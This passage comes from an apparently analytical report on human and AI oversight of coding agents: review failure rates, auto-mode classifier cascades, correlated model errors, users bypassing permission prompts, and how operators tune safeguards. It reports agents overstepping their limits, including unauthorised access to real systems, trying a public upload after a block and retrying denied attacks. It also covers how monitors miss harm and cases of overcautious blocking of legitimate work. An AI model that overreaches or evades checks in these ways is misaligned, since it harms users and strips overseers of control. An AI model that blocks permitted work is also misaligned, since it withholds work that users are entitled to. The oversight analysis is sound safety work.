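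This probably happened because people received no feedback and so couldn't tell that the mix was uneven. After a run of identical answers, they may have felt that a different one was due, as students do when the answer to five multiple-choice questions in a row has been "B". In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. This explanation fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect larger, since it keeps showing people that targets are rare.

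Feedback isn't essential, though, if people already know what to expect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students looked for images of cancerous cells. The experimenters told them how common these images would be, but gave them no feedback during the main part. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. Users of coding agents probably resemble these students more than the galaxy classifiers, because they already know from experience that nearly every command is harmless.

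Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the same experiment, a majority vote among seven students missed more cancerous cells at 10% prevalence than one student did. If each reviewer independently catches a harmful case with probability q, a majority of three catches it with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is lower than q whenever q is below one half. Three reviewers as good as Anthropic's early testers, with q at 0.17, would catch about 8% of dangerous commands by majority vote. If a single objection were enough to stop a command, they would catch about 43%, at the price of more false alarms. Real reviewers share many of the same blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

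This gives an operator a reason to defer fewer cases even if reviewers never tire. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions a day, harm was about nine times as common in the selective checker's queue (0.28%) as in the cautious checker's (0.03%). If reviewers respond to rarity as radiologists do, they should catch a larger share of the harmful actions in the selective checker's queue, although most experiments used much higher rates than either of these.

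A deferral rule can increase the share of rare cases in the human's queue without anyone intending it. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods on a set of chest X-rays in which the rare class made up 3.21% of the training images. Each method deferred about a tenth of all cases but between 38% and 48% of the rare class. If that class was equally rare in the test images, it made up roughly 12% to 16% of the cases sent to the human reader.

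Even with the same images and the same mix of cases, people differ in how well they stay focused. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If so, part of what looks like a strict criterion for reporting a target is inattention.

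### Leaning on the machine

A deferred case usually reaches a person with a machine-made opinion attached, such as a risk score, a summary or the agent's own explanation of why it wants to run the command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. People reviewing an agent's commands have a similar incentive to approve them, because approving takes one click while refusing often means explaining what the agent should do instead.

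Test results can have a similar influence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each wrote six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but they still found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault, participants readily recognised it.

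Participants' confidence did not predict whether they had missed something. Their sense of how thorough they had been was a slightly better predictor, at least when the researchers compared tasks done by the same person. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

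If skilled reviewers miss fewer problems, oversight should get worse over the years as they lose that skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening, and propose ways to redesign the reviewer's job. People who hand over routine work get less practice at it, which leaves them less able to step in when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Much of the evidence in the paper concerns other kinds of automation or other uses of AI, such as writing essays. It makes a slow decline in skill plausible for people who supervise coding agents, but doesn't measure one.

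### People who did better

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants improved during the session, which suggests that tiredness was not the main problem. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may have helped, but they had also just learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

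The warning effect of a visible failure may be brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

People did better still in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the participants had set and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, a false alarm rate of about 6%.

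| Study | What people judged | How common problems were | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shell commands in permission prompts | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that had passed its checks | Silent defects in one task in three, visible ones in another third | 39% of silent defects |
| Yan | Plain-language descriptions of an assistant's actions | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |

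Yan's participants had several advantages. Overreach was common, the session was short, and each prompt described the action in everyday terms, with the recipient or amount. They had also answered questions beforehand about when an assistant should ask permission. Misses are more debatable here than in Anthropic's test, because some people may have welcomed the extra help. Of those who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

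Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them stricter. For a second group of 44 people, a model automatically approved eight necessary actions and left the other ten for them to judge, including all seven cases of overreach. These people spent around 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, which judged all 18 actions. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the first group. If people missed overreach simply because they were tired or rarely saw it, the second group should have done better. The session may have been too short for tiredness to matter in either group, and people may have noticed what the assistant was doing but misjudged what it was entitled to do.

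Unlike these participants, safety staff who read 50 transcripts a week have time, training and no reason to hurry the agent along, so approval fatigue is probably a minor problem for them. But many of their cases come with a model's summary, and serious cases may still be rare. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that use a harmless-looking summary to discourage a human reviewer from opening the underlying record.

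## Can a second AI system resolve the deferred cases?

Developers of coding agents have begun to give a second AI system many of the decisions that users used to make. A model can read a command in seconds and doesn't tire over a long session. Anthropic's classifier also stopped far more of the planted commands than the human testers did.

The two systems are usually arranged in a cascade. A quick check that uses little computing time screens every case and flags anything doubtful, and a slower check reviews only the flagged cases. The quick check can be very cautious because its false alarms take up computing time rather than a person's attention.

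### Two passes over the same command

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade of this kind, and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March 2026. On the quick pass, the model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and answers yes or no, without reasoning, on whether to block. It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it answers no, the command runs. Otherwise, the model rereads the same material with a new final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This slow pass can reuse most of the computation from the quick one.

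| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks a command only if both passes flag it. The slow pass can therefore remove false alarms but can't catch anything the quick pass allowed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. Here it cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the quick pass had flagged, along with 11% of the overreaching ones.

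The 17% miss rate is nine actions out of 52, five or six more than at 6.6%. Even if the 52 were a random sample of overreaching actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The synthetic test is much larger and shows the same tradeoff, but it involves sending secrets to a stranger, where there is probably less doubt about what the user wanted.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who would otherwise read the flags. At the company whose agents perform 100,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful, the quick pass would flag about 8,500 actions, including 18.7 harmful ones. This assumes that every action reaches the classifier and that these error rates hold. If staff carefully review a random 6,000 of the flags and let the rest go ahead, about 8.2 harmful actions get through. If the slow pass reads every flag instead, 3.4 get through. Staff with time to review all 8,500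 just as carefully would let through 3.2, only slightly fewer.

Even after both passes, the company's system would block about 400 harmless actions a day and only 17 harmful ones. The system's usefulness therefore depends largely on how a block affects the agent's work.

### Denial with a reason

For each of those 400 blocks, the agent receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the boundary. A mistaken block usually leads to one retry. Auto mode would be hard to use if every block ended the session or called in the user. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied this, and the user was asked what to do next.

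OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, handles denials in much the same way. Codex has to request permission to do anything beyond its sandbox, and a separate Codex agent judges each request. In the illustrative 10,000 actions mentioned earlier, Codex made 720 requests, all of which the user would have had to review under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them, and only three of the seven denials led to a question for the user.

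According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex tells the agent after a denial not to pursue the same outcome indirectly. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewing agent takes the approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

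Both products also limit how long the agent can keep trying. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after repeated denials, or ends the process if no user is available. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A person who is consulted only at that point sees far fewer requests, and a larger share of them probably deserve attention. This should help with both fatigue and the low-prevalence effect.

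### Tests on synthetic attacks

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review mostly on invented cases, because ordinary work at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions. It denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It also denied 99.3% of actions prompted by three kinds of attack that use injected instructions, which are commands hidden in material the agent reads. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewing agent that these extra cases weren't serious enough to block.

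Auto-review scored 96.1% on a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench. This test counts a run as a success if the reviewing agent would reject any action in it, which is easier than stopping every harmful action.

On harmless work, Auto-review was measured by how often it agreed with people. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved in March 2026. If some of those users approved requests by reflex, Auto-review may have been right to object to a few of the remaining 0.9%.

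Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, also examined auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without auto mode, so the agents themselves supplied nearly all the protection. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of the value of a second check. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement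 may come from the sandbox, which full access removes. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### Fewer serious harms in flagged sessions

The closest thing to a comparison in ordinary use is Anthropic's study of flagged sessions, which found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The study included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

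The percentages don't show how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 6.3% would be 63 serious cases. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be 72. Auto mode would then have more harm despite its lower percentage. Users' choice of mode could also explain part of the gap.

Because the grader is also a model, it may make the same mistakes as the classifier about what the user consented to. It would then count some actions that the classifier wrongly allowed as authorised, and leave them out of the 2.4%. It would also miss some manually approved cases, but probably a smaller share, because no classifier had already removed the cases that both models can identify as harmful. Part of the gap in favour of auto mode may therefore come from these shared mistakes. Having people grade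 a sample, with the option of asking users what they had meant, would help to settle this.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

A cascade can also review work finished long ago, and far more of it than people could. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts in July found three incidents. The scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them.

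Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. At 20 minutes per transcript, 800 people would have needed almost two years to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Recovering all four incidents is a useful check but a weak measure of the catch rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the company already knew what these four looked like. The July failure also shows that later stages of a cascade cannot recover what an earlier stage leaves out. The fourth incident was missed in July because the scan never included its transcript, not because a model misjudged it. Similarly, Claude could not review any transcript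 that the initial scan of the 481 million discarded.

The result also covers only incidents as bad as the four. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported several milder kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

### Do two models make the same mistakes?

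Shared mistakes are dangerous between an agent and its reviewer, because a harmful action takes effect when the agent wrongly proposes it and the reviewer wrongly allows it. The reviewer therefore has to catch the mistakes the agent makes. In auto mode, a mistake shared by the two passes does no extra harm, because a command that the quick pass allows never reaches the slow one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

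p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. If the better model erred only where the other did, both would be wrong in 5% of cases. The researchers measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between models' written answers. At that correlation, both models would be wrong in 2.1% of cases, about four times the rate for unrelated errors.

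Choosing a reviewer from another company may do little to prevent this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on factual claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by company.

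Better models won't necessarily make more independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to checkers that answer only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such checkers that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer.

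Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two.

Shared errors also limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a cheap model that scores essays and chatbot replies against fixed criteria, with larger language models available for the cases it was unsure about. On Jev's most confident errors, the larger models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. The cascades saved a good deal of money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even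 with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters that none of the models guessed.

These results come from factual claims, multiple-choice questions and judgements of written answers, not from decisions about an agent's commands, so we can't use them to estimate how correlated two checkers' errors would be in Claude Code or Codex. But they do show that it is unsafe to calculate the risk by multiplying the two miss rates.

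### A fresh context and different evidence

A model can judge its own work better in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions. The models were more lenient when an action appeared earlier in the conversation as their own than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In a test on code, a model rated a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time in the same reply in which it had written the patches. Simply telling a model that it had written the code didn't produce the bias.

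This supports OpenAI's decision to run Auto-review as a separate agent, even though both agents are versions of Codex. Another reason, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that the working agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat a permission boundary as one more obstacle.

The information a reviewer receives can matter as much as the choice of model. Auto mode's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic's offline monitor also reads the agent's reasoning. The company tested both on the first three incidents it found.

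| Model in the incident | Auto mode's classifier | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have caught it, but only because the model remarked on the harm |

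Each check did badly on one incident that the other handled better. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the offline monitor's input, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to 50%. For the internal research model, the reasoning revealed the incident. Three incidents are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that two checks with different evidence can make up for each other's weaknesses even when both run on Claude models.

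A high denial rate doesn't guarantee the agent will stop. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic expects the fallback to the user to matter in cases like that.

### What did the user agree to?

Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misjudging consent. For instance, the classifier might treat the user's approval of one command as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

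Withholding evidence from the classifier also makes its decisions harder. If an agent wants to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this because hiding the agent's search results also hides any malicious instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at spotting overreach when it could read everything.

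Consent is also harder to trace when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the classifier monitoring the second agent, so every task appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the handover, when it can still compare the assignment with the user's request. It checks again when the work comes back, by reviewing the second agent's record, but can then only attach a warning.

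A user could settle many of these doubts in a few words, as with the branch deletion. Without the user's answer, anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorised under auto mode's instructions. This default is sensible, but it is still a guess about a fact only the user knows.

### When people stop looking

Users notice when a checker wrongly blocks something they want, but a command that it wrongly allows runs without a prompt, and they may find out only if they see the damage. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

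The change could make the classifier harder to evaluate. Anthropic collected its 52 overreaching actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. As fewer employees approve actions by hand, they will refuse fewer, and the first source of test cases will shrink. OpenAI's 99.1% figure also depends on a record of users' own decisions. Neither sample includes actions that nobody noticed.

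Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute for human labels. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and count how often both models accept both claims. Whenever this happens, both models must have accepted a false claim, even if nobody checks the arithmetic. But the method can't detect models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and most of a well-trained checker's errors are likely to be of this kind.

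Having people check the second system's work doesn't guarantee that mistakes get corrected either. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Both companies advise against relying on these systems alone. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. It recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving some commands, and that it does not defend against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Auto-review reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never examined 9,280 of the 10,000 actions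 in OpenAI's example.

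## How do users and operators react to frequent interruptions?

A developer who has to answer a permission prompt every few minutes can't give an agent a long task and walk away. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, acknowledges that some developers skip permission checks altogether. Companies that run checkers are also under pressure, because they pay for the reviews and hear from customers whose harmless work a checker has held up.

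### How many users turn the prompts off?

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let the agent run some or all shell commands (text instructions to a computer's operating system) without asking, according to Anthropic. 62% of users had bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

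The 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for something trivial. The 25% is more worrying, because the agent in those sessions runs nearly everything without asking. But it is a share of sessions rather than people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in an isolated environment, where a bad command can do less damage.

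Many of the rules permit far more than they seem to. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter (a program that runs scripts, such as Python). With such a rule, an agent can write a script that deletes every branch on the shared server and run it as "python cleanup.py" without triggering a prompt. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access; otherwise, about half did. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

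OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its protections off. Users also switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give no percentages, but they say users do this because Codex's default mode requires approval for ordinary network requests and simple scripts, which often makes long background sessions impossible.

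Fatigue only partly explains why people avoid the prompts, because some never want them in the first place. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. A sandbox would often be a safer way to avoid the prompts, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability.

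Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't compensate with more safeguards. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and it can't show what caused them.

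Most people still check some requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 20.6% of the practitioners surveyed said they approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

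Asking people to write better rules in advance may not help much. A third group in Yan's experiment set four standing rules before the simulated assistant began work. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that these rules blocked less overreach than either asking people to approve each action or having a model screen the actions. People chose "ask" for most of the rules, so the prompts returned, and they then approved most of the overreach themselves.

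### What operators do about the cost

Operators can reduce interruptions most directly by replacing the human reviewer with an automated one, as Anthropic did with auto mode and OpenAI did with Auto-review. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. This figure may overstate the benefit, since the most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first, but it helps explain why companies want it. Operators may also accept a higher miss rate to reduce false alarms, as Anthropic did when it added auto mode's slow pass.

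Frequent interruptions also draw complaints. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, classifiers sent many biology and cybersecurity requests to a less capable model. Anthropic said the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and that it intended to reduce false alarms after launch. One critic quoted by SecurityBrief said Anthropic had reported a false alarm rate of roughly 5%, but that legitimate security prompts set off the safeguards significantly more often in the critic's own tests. Routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered them.

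Complaints sometimes change what users see without removing the restriction. Fable 5 originally gave weaker help with requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and began to show users when this happened. He would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

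Operators can also relax the check for particular people. OpenAI says that restrictions intended to prevent harm have caused friction for legitimate security work, and it offers verified professionals access to more permissive models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three tiers of access in October 2026, with less blocking for those who qualify. A request to test a server for weaknesses is less likely to be harmful if it comes from someone whose job is to protect that server. This lowers the estimate of p in the earlier calculation, which can justify allowing the request. The vetting has to be good, because someone who steals a verified account also gets the weaker check.

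Developers can also make delays easier to tolerate by letting users switch models. OpenAI says that when a request to GPT-5.6 needs additional safety checks, the user sees a message offering to retry it with a faster but possibly less capable model. An impatient user can then continue without turning off the check on the stronger model.

The operator can raise the threshold, as Meta did for some of its automated content moderation in 2025. OpenAI describes a similar choice in automated code review, where developers can instruct the reviewing model to report only the most certain problems.

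### A threshold can move by itself

A checker can become laxer even if nobody decides to accept more risk. Suppose staff have time to review K of the N actions that agents take each day, starting with the highest-scoring. If N doubles and the number of staff stays the same, the share reviewed halves, and an action needs a higher score to reach a reviewer.

The selective checker from the earlier example deferred 5,000 of 100,000 actions, including 14 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose traffic doubles with the same mix of actions, but staff still read 5,000, which are now the top 2.5% by score instead of the top 5%. Suppose also that these include half of the harmful actions. Reviewers still catch 80% of the harmful actions they read, and unreviewed actions go ahead.

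| | Before | After traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions | 20 | 40 |
| Actions reviewed | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share reviewed | 5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful actions reviewed | 14 | 20 |
| Harmful actions stopped by reviewers | 11.2 | 16 |
| Harmful actions blocked by the checker | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 7.8 | 22 |

Traffic has doubled, but the harm that gets through has nearly tripled. A manager who saw only the team's own records might conclude that review had improved, because staff read as many actions as before, catch the same share of the harmful ones they see, and stop 16 harmful actions a day instead of 11.2.

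Fixing the threshold in the policy wouldn't prevent this. The checker would then defer 10,000 actions a day, staff would read 5,000, and the rest would go ahead by default. If staff reviewed actions in order of arrival, they would see about 14 harmful ones and stop 11.2, so 26.8 would get through. That is worse than raising the threshold openly, because reviewers would spend time on less suspicious actions while more suspicious ones went ahead.

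Better ranking can offset some of the effect of growth in traffic. If the top 2.5% had included 34 of the 40 harmful actions, reviewers would have stopped 27.2 and the miss rate would have fallen from 39% to 27%. An operator therefore can't work out the change in risk from the share of cases reviewed alone. But unless the ranking improves or the company hires more reviewers, growth in traffic has the same effect as deciding to relax the check.

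### Correction or lost protection?

Relaxing a checker can be the right decision, and Fable 5's biology safeguards are a plausible example. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It then consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In August 2026, it reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a less capable model. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results would benefit most, while work in areas such as virology and toxicology would still trigger the switch.

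A less intrusive checker can even prevent more harm, if it keeps people from switching it off. Let b be the share of harmful actions that happen in sessions without the checker, and M the miss rate in the sessions that have it. If nothing else stops the unchecked actions, the overall miss rate is

b + (1 − b)M

A stricter system can miss more harmful actions overall if it annoys users into turning it off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict system misses 5% of the harmful actions it checks, but a quarter of all harmful actions happen in sessions where annoyed users have turned it off. Its overall miss rate is about 29%. If a more relaxed system misses 15% of the harmful actions it checks, but only 5% of all harmful actions happen while it is off, its overall miss rate is about 19%. Anthropic's figures don't show how much less often users bypass the system when prompts become rarer.

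Turning off a check also does more harm if the check worked well. If users were as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers, turning off manual prompts would raise the miss rate for dangerous commands from about 86% to 100%. Turning off auto mode's classifier would raise it from 11% to 100% on the same commands. An operator therefore has much more reason to worry about users who bypass a good automated check than about users who turn off prompts they never read.

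The same relaxation can also remove protection without anyone noticing. Suppose Fable 5's classifier had diverted 10,000 biology requests before the August update. After an 85% reduction, 8,500 of those would reach the stronger model. The update would have removed only false alarms if they all came from students and patients, but it would have been a serious mistake if ten came from someone trying to make a weapon. The reduction would be 85% in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change.

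Earlier announcements have the same gap. In September 2025, CyberScoop quoted Anthropic as saying that it had cut false alarms from its classifiers for dangerous weapons tenfold since it first described them, and by half since May. The classifiers could have become better at ranking dangerous content above harmless content, with no increase in misses. Anthropic could also have raised the threshold for flagging content, which would probably have increased misses.

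Auditors can check whether a change has let more harm through by comparing how much harm they find among allowed actions before and after it. Randomly sampling everything the checker allows is an inefficient way to do this. Suppose the operator of a selective checker raises the threshold so that it defers 2,500 of 100,000 daily actions instead of 5,000, and four harmful actions a day that reviewers would have seen now go ahead. Auditors sampling from all allowed actions would have to read more than 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding even one harmful action. If they sampled only from actions that the old threshold would have deferred and the new one allows, they would need to read about 1,900, which they could spread over several weeks.

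Most operators find friction much easier to measure than harm. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks for approval, how often Auto-review refuses, how much delay it adds, how often users overrule it and which commands it frequently flags. Nearly all of these measures could improve if Auto-review became too lenient. OpenAI also runs tests in which people and AI systems try to get dangerous actions approved. These tests would reveal some kinds of leniency, but not how much harm gets through in ordinary use.

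Complaints also arrive sooner than evidence of harm. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a blog article, reports that OpenAI changed the instructions for Codex's automatic reviewer on 9 July 2026 and restored the previous version on 13 July. It says the new instructions made the reviewer block ordinary uploads to private code repositories, although the release note it quotes mentions only "a prompting regression". If the article is right, users noticed within days that the reviewer had become too strict. If it had become too lenient instead, they might have noticed nothing until an agent did something harmful.

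### When companies tighten the check

Some changes have made restrictions tighter. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a larger safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more low-risk requests in order to be more likely to catch dangerous ones. In August 2026, OpenAI changed Codex so that choosing a model specialised in cybersecurity turns on stricter defaults, according to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026). Under these defaults, the agent can write only in its workspace and has to request approval for anything beyond it. Auto-review handles the requests if it is available, and otherwise the user does.

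An employer can also remove the option to bypass the check. OpenAI's configuration for its own use of Codex permits only two sandbox modes, one for reading and one for writing inside the workspace, so staff can't switch to Full Access. It also turns on Auto-review. Without that, staff would still get all the prompts that made them want to bypass the check.

When its reviewers were overloaded in 2026, Anthropic stopped the work that created their cases. Its models learn partly in reinforcement learning environments, sets of tasks that reward a model for succeeding. A flawed environment can reward cheating, and the model may then cheat in other work. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each flagged environment, and problems were accumulating faster than staff could fix them.

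In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as cheating, broken tasks or incorrect settings. It reinstated these only after they were fixed. The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up without lowering the standard for returning an environment to training.

After Claude's unauthorised access to real systems came to light in July, Anthropic also paused higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused, either until people could review them manually or until a better classifier was ready. This is quarantine in the strict sense, because an environment cannot affect a model while it is paused.

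Anthropic could do this because it controlled both the supply of environments and the training that depended on them. The delay held up its own work, and a training environment can wait several weeks without anyone outside the company losing work. A coding agent's user has less reason to wait and can often turn off the check. Anthropic has begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing automated warnings because its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some. This will probably add work for each flagged environment.

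## What has content moderation shown?

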